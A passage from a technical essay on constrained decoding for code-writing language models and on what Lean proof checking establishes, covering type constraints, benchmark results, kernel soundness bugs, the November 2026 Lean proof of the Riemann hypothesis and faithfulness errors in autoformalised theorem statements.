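An ordinary type checker cannot help here because it checks finished programs. It reports an error for the text up to `num`, just as it would for text that no continuation could make valid. The decoder must determine whether some continuation would give the expression the type `string`. Type theorists use the term type inhabitation for the general problem of whether any expression of a given type exists.

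Mündler and colleagues answer the question by searching a graph. Its nodes are types, and its edges are the operations that lead from one type to another. For example, accessing `toString` on a number leads to the type of functions that take no arguments and return a string, and calling such a function leads to string. If string is the target type, the decoder allows `.toString`. If no path reaches the target, the decoder blocks the continuation.

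An automaton runs this search character by character as the model writes. Its states record the position in the parse, the declared names and the type that the current expression must have. They also allow for unfinished names. If the program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, an expression that so far reads `x` could still have either type. The automaton also checks that functions return a value on every path. In one example, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but didn't handle the case where the loop finds none. The constraint prevented the model from ending the function there, and the model added `return 1`, which was correct.

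Some operations can make types more complex without limit, so the search might never stop. To prevent this, the search skips most types that are more complex than both its starting type and its target. The resulting checker is sound but incomplete. Any path it finds can become real code, with constants such as 0 filling in missing arguments, but it may miss a path and block a token that a correct program needs.

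Computing a full mask with this checker took longer than the five-minute limit on every problem. So the decoder draws a token, checks only that one, and draws again from the remaining tokens if that token fails. This gives each token the same probability as a mask would. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4 per cent of the time. The median time per problem rose by 39 per cent on one problem set and 52 per cent on the other.

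### What the type constraint gained

Mündler and colleagues tested models of 2 to 34 billion parameters on 159 problems from one collection, with four attempts each, and 384 from another. They compared the type constraint with an ideal syntax mask, under which every program with a syntax error would have compiled. When the models wrote programs from a description, the ideal mask would have removed 9.0 per cent of the compilation errors on the first collection and 4.8 per cent on the second. The type constraint removed 74.8 and 56.0 per cent.

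The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5 to 5.5 per cent when models wrote programs or translated them from Python, partly because most programs already compiled. Of the 636 programs Qwen2.5 32B wrote for the first collection, only 17 failed to compile, and its pass rate rose from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent. The average gain was larger, 37 per cent, when models repaired programs that did not compile. Gemma 2 2B repaired 20.9 per cent of such programs correctly, up from 11.6 per cent.

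The procedure behind these figures favours the constraint. Because their checker covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues imitated a complete one by keeping every unconstrained program that compiled and using the constraint only to rewrite the rest. A program that does not compile fails its tests, so rewriting it could never lower the score. Rewriting also gave the model a second attempt, and the paper does not report how many problems a second unconstrained attempt would have solved. The results are therefore good evidence for using a type constraint on retries, but weak evidence for using one from the start. When Biagiola and colleagues applied one from the start, unconstrained generation usually solved more problems.

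Some compilation errors remained because the model never finished its code. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `sort` on a number. The constraint led it to call `toString` instead, and it then added one method call after another until it reached the output limit.

Type constraints may help more in stricter or rarer languages. Mündler and colleagues cite tests on difficult Rust problems in which 18 to 39 per cent of the programs written by three leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not compile. The rates for OCaml and Haskell were 40 to 60 per cent. Newer models probably do much better, which leaves type constraints less room to help.

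### A prefix as a set of programs

The TypeScript checker took more than 11,000 lines of Python to enforce one property of part of one language. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general tool. The user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break some requirement. ChopChop treats a prefix as the set of all programs that complete it, and the prefix is viable if any remain after pruning.

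Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, such as 5+7, and the model has written 1+2. There are two cases.

- The number 2 is complete. The pruner for odd numbers removes every sum in this set, because 2 is even.
- More digits follow. The same pruner leaves sums whose second number ends in an odd digit, such as 1+21 and 1+225. A second pruner removes sums with an odd total, but 1+21 makes 22 and stays.

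The prefix 1+2 is therefore viable. If the next token is `+`, the number 2 is complete and nothing is left, so the decoder blocks it. It allows the digit 2, because 1+22 can still become 1+221, which equals 222.

Both sets are infinite, but they have finite descriptions that refer to themselves, such as "a sum is a number, or a sum followed by + and a number". The pruners rewrite these descriptions without listing the sets' members. For example, a sum is even if its two parts are both even or both odd. When the pruners reach a description they have already handled, they link to the earlier result and stop.

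A context-free grammar could also enforce this requirement, with one symbol for sums that have an even total and another for the rest. ChopChop is more useful where the number of symbols would grow without limit. Nagy and colleagues used it for two such properties. The first task for the models was to rewrite an arithmetic expression as an equivalent one, and the second was to write TypeScript that passes the type checker. The researchers ran three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. The totals below are for successful runs, which for TypeScript means only that the program compiled.

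| Task | Runs | Free | Grammar only | Grammar and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an expression | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| The same, with a prompt that marks off the code | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| Write TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look. The models were small, Nagy and colleagues had invented the language for the test, and unconstrained outputs often failed for containing explanations or code in another language. With the constraint on, any output the decoder returns is equivalent by construction, so the last column counts how often the model finished within 150 seconds.

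In the TypeScript row, the grammar alone did worse than no constraint. It covered only a small part of TypeScript, so it blocked programs that the real compiler would have accepted. Because the grammar left out `new Array`, models sometimes wrote `newArray(...)` instead, a call to a function that does not exist. The type constraint blocks such calls, and adding it made ChopChop do better than unconstrained generation, even with the same narrow grammar. The decoder of Mündler and colleagues, which covers more of the language, produced 1,035 programs that compiled.

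The rewriting task also shows that a grammar may exclude little. Under the grammar alone, one model's answer began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable". In the test language, names written side by side form a function call, so the sentence parses as a call to `Here` with the other words as arguments. The equivalence constraint blocks it, because a program full of undefined names cannot be equivalent to the original. When the same model had to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale` under the grammar alone, it produced a well-formed program that left out the first `start +`. The equivalence constraint would have kept the model from stopping at that program.

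Sometimes a constraint detects a mistake too late. One model declared a variable as a constant and then wrote a loop that needed to change it. A type constraint blocks the change, but the decoder cannot undo the declaration, which is many tokens back. According to Nagy and colleagues, models usually fail to recover from such conflicts and fill the rest of the program with useless code, white space or comments.

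### Following the rules and reaching the goal

A text can obey every rule and still fail at its task. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) distinguishes following the rules from completing the task in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves coloured blocks into a target arrangement. The grammar fixes the names of the moves. Further rules describe the puzzle, for example that a hand holding one block cannot pick up another. A plan that repeatedly picks up block A and puts it down again follows all the rules but never stacks A on B.

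The decoder uses answer set grammars, which attach logical rules to a context-free grammar much as attribute grammars attach attributes. No context-free grammar can require equal numbers of a, b and c, so the rules count each run of letters on the way up the parse tree and reject the tree if the counts differ. For Blocksworld, the rules track where the blocks are, and a solver checks each possible next token against the rules.

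Albinhassan and colleagues left the goal out of the rules because otherwise every puzzle would need its own grammar. Instead, they added a search that tries many plans and scores each by its estimated distance from the goal. The table gives percentages for two Llama models on 50 puzzles.

| Method | 1B: follows the rules | 1B: reaches the goal | 70B: follows the rules | 70B: reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
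| Free | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Grammar only | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Grammar and puzzle rules | 100 | 6 | 100 | 40 |
| The same, with search | 100 | 76 | 100 | 98 |

The grammar made no difference because every plan was grammatical without it. The puzzle rules made every plan executable, but most plans still missed the goal. Most of the gain came from the search, which needs a goal that a program can measure. Most requests for code, unlike puzzles, don't come with such a goal.

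With the same search, the small model reached the goal in 76 per cent of the puzzles when the rules kept it among executable plans, but in only 12 per cent without any constraint. Over the full set of 600 puzzles, the 70B model with rules and search solved 96.8 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 98.5 per cent without a mask.

### Leaving the question to a solver

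A type checker accepts many programs that crash. *AGDecode* gives this unfinished example in the language C:

```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The function `malloc` reserves memory and returns its address, or a null address if no memory is free. Writing to a null address is an error, and so is dividing by `num` when `num` is 0. Whether either error can occur depends on the values that variables can have when the program reaches that point, which types do not record. A pruner in the style of ChopChop would need a separate symbol for each possible combination of values, so the descriptions would become far too large.

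*AGDecode* instead extends attribute grammars to unfinished trees. The parts the model has not yet written are holes in the tree, and the attributes that depend on them become unknowns. The attribute rules become logical conditions, and an automatic solver looks for a way to fill the holes that satisfies all of them. In the small language with declarations, suppose the model has written `str foo =`. The missing expression must have the type String. It cannot be a number, a variable (the symbol table is empty), or a sum (the language does not add strings). Only a string constant is left, so the solver accepts `"bar"` and rejects `5`.

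For C, the division rule requires a nonzero divisor, and similar rules cover null addresses and uninitialized variables. In one test, the model wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the address `arr` is null, and the solver later allowed the model to start reading from the array with `arr[`. Without the `assert` line, the solver blocked the opening bracket.

In tests on 77 programming problems, 22 to 25 per cent of the solver's checks hit a five-second limit without reaching an answer. Confirming that a token was acceptable took a median of one to two seconds, so a 300-token program could take ten minutes. The slowest checks came in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the index might be `i`, a sum that starts with `i` or a longer name, and the solver had to consider all of these possibilities. Most of them were gone by the end of the statement, so the check was simple again.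 *AGDecode* therefore suggests checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails, which amounts to filtering one statement at a time.

The paper's only evidence that the method works is a set of individual examples. The paper does not count how many programs were safe or solved their problems, or compare them with programs written without the constraints. The method's rules also leave out most of how C handles memory, so they cannot exclude memory errors in general.

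### Blocking good programs or admitting bad ones

A program may be unable to decide whether an unfinished text can be completed correctly, even when finished texts are easy to check. For example, a program can check any finished proof of a sentence G line by line. But to decide whether the empty text is a viable prefix of such a proof, it would have to decide whether G has a proof, and no program can do that for every G. Nagy and colleagues note that type safety also has no checker that is both sound and complete in general.

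Designers therefore have to choose what the checker does when it cannot tell.

| Checker | When in doubt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues, types | blocks the token | finished programs pass the type checker, but some correct programs are out of reach |
| Nagy and colleagues, types | allows the token | all correct programs in the supported language stay possible, but the model can reach a dead end |
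| *AGDecode*, conservative mode | blocks the token | a slow solver rules out correct programs |
| *AGDecode*, speculative mode | allows the token and checks again later | a later check may fail, with no sign of which token was at fault |

A final check can catch the mistake when a mask allows too much, but it cannot recover a program that the mask kept the model from writing. ChopChop tests the complete text before returning it, so a program that breaks the constraint never reaches the user, although the time spent on it is lost.

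Dead ends are common in practice. In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) had three sizes of Qwen3 translate questions about pictures into short programs that compute the answer. Their decoder keeps a graph of the unfinished program and blocks tokens that would break its rules, for example by giving an operation the wrong number of inputs. The table gives the percentage of programs that followed the rules and, after the slash, the percentage that gave the right answer.

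| Model | Free | Grammar only | Grammar and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4.3 / 2.3 | 48.7 / 28.0 | 73.7 / 36.0 |
| 8B | 60.3 / 38.7 | 61.0 / 37.3 | 79.7 / 40.0 |
| 14B | 55.4 / 37.7 | 58.3 / 36.7 | 73.3 / 37.3 |

At least a fifth of the programs still broke the rules, probably because the model had reached a point where no continuation could satisfy them. The smallest model improved a lot with the constraint. For the largest, the constraint raised the share of programs that followed the rules by 15 percentage points over the grammar alone, but it raised the share of right answers by less than one point, leaving it just below the unconstrained model's. Most of the programs that the constraint repaired still gave wrong answers.

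In *Language Models Need Some Space*, a poster at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Cesario (2026) argues that a constraint should exclude every incorrect program, but reports that overly strict constraints can significantly reduce a model's ability to follow the user's intent and write working code. Cesario attributes this to a mismatch between the language the model has learned and the narrower one the checker accepts. Cesario also worked on the TypeScript and TOML experiments by Biagiola and colleagues, so this finding is not independent of them.

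Cesario's proposed remedies all reduce the number of ways to write the same thing, by changing the training data, the programming language or the model's design. If each program could be written in only one way, a checker could not block the form the model is most likely to write while allowing another. But these remedies would require retraining models or redesigning languages, and masks are appealing partly because they work with existing models and languages.

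### Requirements that a wrong answer can meet

All these constraints check the output against a requirement written in a formal language, and a wrong answer can meet that requirement. In the `parseInt` example, the type constraint requires only a string, so it would also allow `num.toString(2)`, which writes the number in binary. The program would compile, but for the input 5, `parseInt` would receive the string "101" and return 101.

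In the divisor function, the constraint also forced the model to return some number, and its choice of 1 happened to be right. `return 7` would have passed the same check. A stricter constraint could require the result to be the largest divisor below the input, but someone would have to write that condition, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

Equivalence to a reference program is a much stronger requirement, because it fixes the result for every input, but the constraint accepts only programs that its rules can show to be equivalent. ChopChop recognises two expressions as equivalent if a list of rewriting rules, such as replacing x + y with y + x, leads from one to the other. Nagy and colleagues looked through 600 outputs from the runs without the equivalence constraint and found 8 that a reader could consider equivalent to the reference program, but that the constraint would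 have blocked because the rules did not connect them.

Even a perfect equivalence test would accept the original expression, unchanged, as an answer to a request to rewrite it. The method also needs a correct reference program. If the reference contains a mistake, every program the mask allows contains it too, and the mask blocks the corrected version.

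## Whether passing a proof checker settles that a theorem is true

A type constraint lets wrong programs through when it requires less than the user wants. If the user wants a proof of a particular statement, a program can check for exactly that. A proof checker examines only the form of a text, as a parser does, but its acceptance can establish that the statement is true.

Rules of inference preserve truth. For example, one rule derives G from F and (F → G), and G is true in any structure where F and (F → G) are both true. A proof that starts from true axioms and uses only such rules therefore never reaches a false statement. A program can confirm that each step fits a rule without knowing what the symbols mean.

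A program can check a finished proof that a sentence is valid, because the proof has finitely many steps and each one either fits a rule or doesn't. No program can decide for every sentence whether it is valid.

### Proofs as typed objects

Lean checks proofs by type checking. A proposition is a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A proof of F ∧ G is a pair of proofs, one for each half. A proof of F → G is a function that turns any proof of F into a proof of G. The negation ¬F abbreviates F → False, where False is a proposition with no proofs.

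Three lines are enough to state and prove that no object both has a property P and lacks it:

```
theorem no_contradiction (α : Type) (P : α → Prop) :
    ¬ ∃ x, P x ∧ ¬ P x :=
  fun ⟨x, h⟩ => h.2 h.1
```

The first line introduces α, any type of objects, and P, any property of them. The second line is the statement, ¬∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) in the notation of the small grammar. The third line is the proof. It is a function whose input is a supposed counterexample, an object x with a proof h that x has P and lacks it. The parts have these types:

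```
h          P x ∧ ¬P x
h.1        P x               first half of h
h.2        P x → False       second half of h, written out
h.2 h.1    False             the function h.2 applied to h.1
```

The function turns any supposed counterexample into a proof of `False`, as the second line requires, so the kernel accepts it. If the third line used `h.1 h.2` instead, Lean would report an error because `h.1` is not a function.

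The kernel checks the finished proof object, regardless of who or what produced it. Most Lean users write tactics, commands that search for a proof and build the object. A faulty tactic or a language model's mistake can waste time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false statement.

The kernel sometimes has to calculate to compare two types. For example, it accepts a proof of 5 = 2 + 3 by calculating that both sides are the same number. Lean's theory permits equalities that no program can always detect, so the kernel may fail to accept a correct proof, but this does not make it accept a wrong one.

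### Why no mask can guarantee a proof

Suppose a masked decoder is meant to write only proofs of a fixed statement G. The argument that such a decoder never gets stuck assumes that its language, here the set of those proofs, contains at least one string. This is obvious for the grammar of a programming language, but in this case it means assuming that G has a proof.

The empty text is a viable prefix exactly when G is provable, so a sound and complete checker that worked for every G would decide provability.

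No program can decide which statements Lean can prove, provided that Lean never proves that a machine halts when it does not. Lean can prove that a halting machine halts by retracing its run, so a program that decided provability would also decide which machines halt, and no program can do that.

Knowing that G is provable is enough only for the first step, because long proofs contain lemmas. In Lean, `have h : H :=` states a lemma H and opens its proof. Once the model has written this, the text is viable only if H is provable too, so the checker would have to judge the provability of every lemma the model might propose.

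A mask can avoid the problem by restricting the model to statements whose provability a program can decide, such as those about addition alone. It can allow only continuations of a known proof, but then the model is unnecessary. It can also permit `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Every statement then has a completion, but the finished text may prove nothing.

Finding a proof can be hard even where provability is decidable. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (Molnár, 2026) cites a theorem that, in a logic whose only connective is "if … then", deciding whether a formula is provable is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Checking a written proof is easy by comparison.

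Systems that prove theorems with language models use the kernel to filter the model's attempts, with no guarantee of how many they will need. Searching in parallel for a proof of the goal's negation doesn't guarantee that the search will end either, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation in Lean, if Lean is consistent.

### Axioms and missing proofs

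A proof establishes its conclusion only relative to the axioms it uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | treating two propositions as equal if each implies the other |
| `Classical.choice` | picking an object from any type that has at least one |
| `Quot.sound` | treating related objects as equal after grouping them into classes |

Users can add further axioms, including false ones, and they can leave proofs out. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof uses, directly or through the results it refers to.

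```
theorem wrong : ∃ n : Nat, n < n := sorry
#print axioms wrong
```

The statement, ∃x L(x, x) for the natural numbers, is false, but Lean compiles the first line with only a warning. The second line's output lists `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the `sorry` placeholder. If the user had instead declared an axiom called `shortcut` and derived the theorem from it, the list would contain `shortcut`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore requires that the list contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

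An assumption can also appear in the theorem statement itself. A proof of "if H, then G" may need no unusual axiom, but it doesn't establish G until someone proves H. A reader can find this gap by reading the statement, but an audit of the axioms won't reveal it.

Writing a proof in Lean can expose a claim that the original argument assumes without proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes formalising a long argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive squares. Lean accepted the reductions one by one. To formalise the last step, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and then saw that the whole argument depended on this claim and the manuscript did not prove it.

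A Lean file can look like a finished proof even when its list of axioms shows a reason to doubt it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example. For a one-character piece at an enormous position in a string, the logical definition of a Lean function for extracting substrings gave the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. The tactic `native_decide` trusts the results of compiled code, so Lean could prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not. From that contradiction, it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

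The editor marked the theorem as checked. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because `native_decide` had added an axiom stating that the compiled result was correct. `#print axioms` listed that axiom next to the three standard ones.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

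Mathematicians could accept the proof before anyone could explain it. They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the archive met all four.

**The statement is correct.** Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. With s ranging over the complex numbers and n over the natural numbers, it is

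```
∀s ((ζ(s) = 0 ∧ ¬∃n (s = −2(n + 1)) ∧ s ≠ 1) → Re(s) = ½)
```

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean*, recount that the first announced version of the statement lacked this condition. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the arbitrary value happened to be 0, the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the omission did not make the statement false. Experts had examined this definition for years without a proof to test against it.

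Dozens of people compiled the archive without errors, though this can take a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until he had compiled it on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

The code in Alpöge's archive proves the intended statements. A familiar name could refer to a new definition somewhere in its 175,187 files, so volunteers wrote a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Two programs compared this file with the archive. One of them, Comparator, checks that the names, the types and the definitions that the statements depend on all agree, and rejects any solution that uses an axiom outside the standard three. All five theorems matched. Two are forms of the Riemann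 hypothesis, and three are statements of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function.

The proof is valid. Lean can export a proof as plain data, which other kernels can check without running any of the original code. The exported proof was 61.6 gigabytes. Within hours of the release, Sutherland (2026) published results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and others added theirs.

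| Kernel | Relation to the others | Result for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | the official kernel | accepted every file |
| nanoda | written independently in Rust | accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | follows the official kernel closely | accepted every file, five of them after a rise in its step limit |
| con-leche | written in Lean, with a proof of consistency | accepted the export in about 3 minutes |
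| con-ron | a translation of con-leche into Rust | accepted the export |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its data types. A newer version of con-leche supported that type. The community's statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that its run on the full export was still unfinished the following morning. The kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 files separately.

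On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the official kernel, a hardened version of it and the other four all accepted the export the next day in a five-hour run. Molnár repeated the check in under four hours on one workstation, using eight of its 20 processor cores. Both the long and short versions depend only on the three standard axioms.

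### When a kernel is wrong

Lean's kernel has accepted a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

The bug concerned types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To check such a type, the kernel replaces the inner list with an auxiliary type. This replacement dropped any parameter that the construction did not use, so the kernel never checked it. An expression with a type error could go undetected there and lead to a proof of False. Lean's front end would have caught the error, but the code sent its definitions directly to the kernel.

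The refutation also passed nanoda, because the copy that checked it was a week old and had a different bug. That copy examined the hidden expression but didn't verify one name inside it. The developers had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical about independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), writing that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an AI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second kernel, had caught all of them. The researchers were looking for bugs, so nobody had offered the faulty proofs as real results, but the search shows that a second kernel can catch errors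 that the first one misses.

A second kernel is less useful the more it shares with the first. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Molnár's run ended with seven acceptances, but nanoda ran twice and two of the kernels were variants of Lean's own. The kernels in the table fall into roughly three families: Lean's own and lean4lean; nanoda; and con-leche and con-ron.

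Proving a kernel correct gives stronger protection. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes the proof for con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, set theory contains a structure in which all the accepted statements are true. False is not true in any structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, points out that such a proof covers Lean's logic as well as the program, so it answers the worry that the rules might be inconsistent.

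The proof has to assume that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the two are not entirely independent. The proof also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. The Rust translation reduces the risk of a compiler error, because the same error is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

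If Lean accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the consistency of Lean's rules is enough to guarantee that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality, due to Guy Robin, that limits the sum of the divisors of every number above 5,040. If the hypothesis were false, the divisors of some number above 5,040 would add up to more than the limit, and a finite calculation would show it. Lean could carry out that calculation and refute the hypothesis, which would contradict the accepted proof and make Lean's rules inconsistent.

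The same reasoning does not work for every statement. For example, a consistent system might prove that a machine halts when it actually runs forever, because no finite calculation would expose the error.

### A condition defined as "True"

J. L. Nielsen objected to the content of the Riemann proof in a manuscript dated the day the proof was released. Nielsen traced the argument back from the final theorem to a condition with a geometric name, `anyGeometry`, which is defined as True, a proposition with a trivial proof. The archive also contains a more demanding condition, `geoOf`, but the proof does not use it. Nielsen also found degenerate geometric objects and equalities that held by definition, and concluded that the archive proves only the tautology "RiemannHypothesis = RiemannHypothesis".

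Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirms the observation about `anyGeometry` but rejects the conclusion. The following example adapts Schiller's.

```
structure Certificate (n : Nat) where
  geometry : True
  total : n = 3 + 4

def c : Certificate 7 := ⟨trivial, rfl⟩

theorem seven : 7 = 3 + 4 := c.total
```

A certificate for a number n has two parts. The first requires nothing, despite its impressive name, so `trivial` proves it. The second requires that n equal 3 + 4, which `rfl` proves for 7 by calculation. The theorem's conclusion comes from the second part, so the empty first part does not weaken it.

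A trivially true hypothesis is harmless, because a proof of "if True, then G" gives G. But Lean can prove "if False, then G" for every G, so a theorem with an impossible hypothesis doesn't show that G is true. The theorem in Alpöge's archive has no hypotheses. Its type is the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel would not accept a proof of "RiemannHypothesis = RiemannHypothesis" in its place, because that proof has a different type.

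Schiller also examined how the proof uses the condition. The build took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. A program then started from the final theorem and followed every reference to a definition, theorem or axiom, reaching 1,478,219 of these constants. They included `anyGeometry`, nine constants down the shortest chain from the theorem, but not `geoOf`.

The proof stores its evidence for the condition in a two-part certificate, much like the example. Lean code can extract information from such an object by reading one of its parts or by splitting it into cases. The program found two places that read the geometric part, and both immediately packed it into a new certificate. It found a third that read only the other part, a claim about lattices, and none that split the certificate or the evidence into cases. Schiller first tried the program on a small test file with four deliberate uses of a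 certificate, and it found all four.

The search could miss a use in which the proof passes the evidence whole to another theorem. Schiller did not delete the condition and rebuild the archive, so the audit does not show that the proof would work without it. Schiller also did not trace the degenerate objects or the equalities that hold by definition. But the logical argument does not depend on these checks, because a condition that is always true cannot supply information that the rest of the proof lacks.

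Nielsen had also objected that the height, which the proof uses as an intermediate value between two others, was just an explicit formula with no independent geometric origin. Schiller answers with the inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y². Let H = (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ H, and doubling both sides gives the result. H was chosen to make the proof work, but the inequality is still true. An intermediate value needs no independent origin, provided that the inequalities on both sides of it hold.

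Part of Nielsen's criticism still holds. The names in the archive suggest a geometric argument, but the formal definitions do not contain it, at least for this condition, so a reader cannot learn from the definitions why the hypothesis is true. Schiller did not find the part of the 1.48 million constants that forces the zeros onto the line. That would be suspicious if only one kernel had accepted the proof, since a proof that exploited a bug might also seem to lack such a part. But several kernels accepted it, including one with a proof of consistency, so a bug is very unlikely to be the explanation. A 76,000-line version also gives mathematicians far less to search.

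The dispute is easier to judge when three questions are kept separate. Derivability is whether the statement follows from the axioms by Lean's rules. Unhelpful names and empty intermediate conditions do not affect it. Soundness is whether the checking program applies those rules correctly, which Lean's kernel failed to do with the Collatz refutation. Faithfulness is whether the formal statement expresses the claim people care about.

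Proof-checking kernels cannot settle whether a formalization is faithful to the original mathematics, even if several accept the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people settled this question by reading a one-line definition and the library beneath it. Fukui argues that this reading is now the real review, since a kernel can do the checking that referees used to do. The reading is much harder when no vetted definition exists or when a machine has translated a whole paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify.

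## Whether the formula says what was meant

When Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Mathlib already contained a formal statement that experts had examined for years. Most theorems have no such statement. In autoformalisation, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean, the translating model usually writes both the statement and the proof. If the statement is wrong, the kernel checks the proof against it and cannot detect the error, because the kernel never receives the informal source.

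### Hypotheses and quantifiers

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. The set must also contain at least one point, which textbooks often leave unsaid. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of the theorem, shown here without proofs:

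```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
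```

All three type-check, but only `evt_A` is faithful. `evt_B` is false because it lacks the hypothesis that K is non-empty. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, but it has no point at which a function could attain a maximum.

`evt_C` has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It requires only that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(x) at least as large as f(y), which is always true when x = y. The statement therefore holds for every function on every set, and `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl _⟩` proves it without using continuity or compactness. This mistake is more dangerous than the one in `evt_B`, which nobody can prove, because a reader who sees a checked theorem called "extreme value theorem" may cite it for a result it does not contain.

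A translation can also add to a hypothesis. Take the fact that the terms of a convergent series tend to 0:

```
theorem terms_to_zero (b : ℕ → ℝ) (t : ℝ) (h : HasSum b t) :
    Filter.Tendsto b Filter.atTop (nhds 0)
```

The hypothesis `HasSum b t` requires the terms to add up to t in any order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but adding its terms in a different order can give a different total, so the Lean theorem does not cover it. The theorem is true but weaker than the English sentence. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, found a translation in which `HasSum` had narrowed the claim this way. Two model judges and two of three human reviewers had accepted the translation.

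A theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other is true whatever its conclusion, and logicians call it vacuously true. The next example uses numbers from an error that Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) report in *FaithformBench*:

```
theorem power (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

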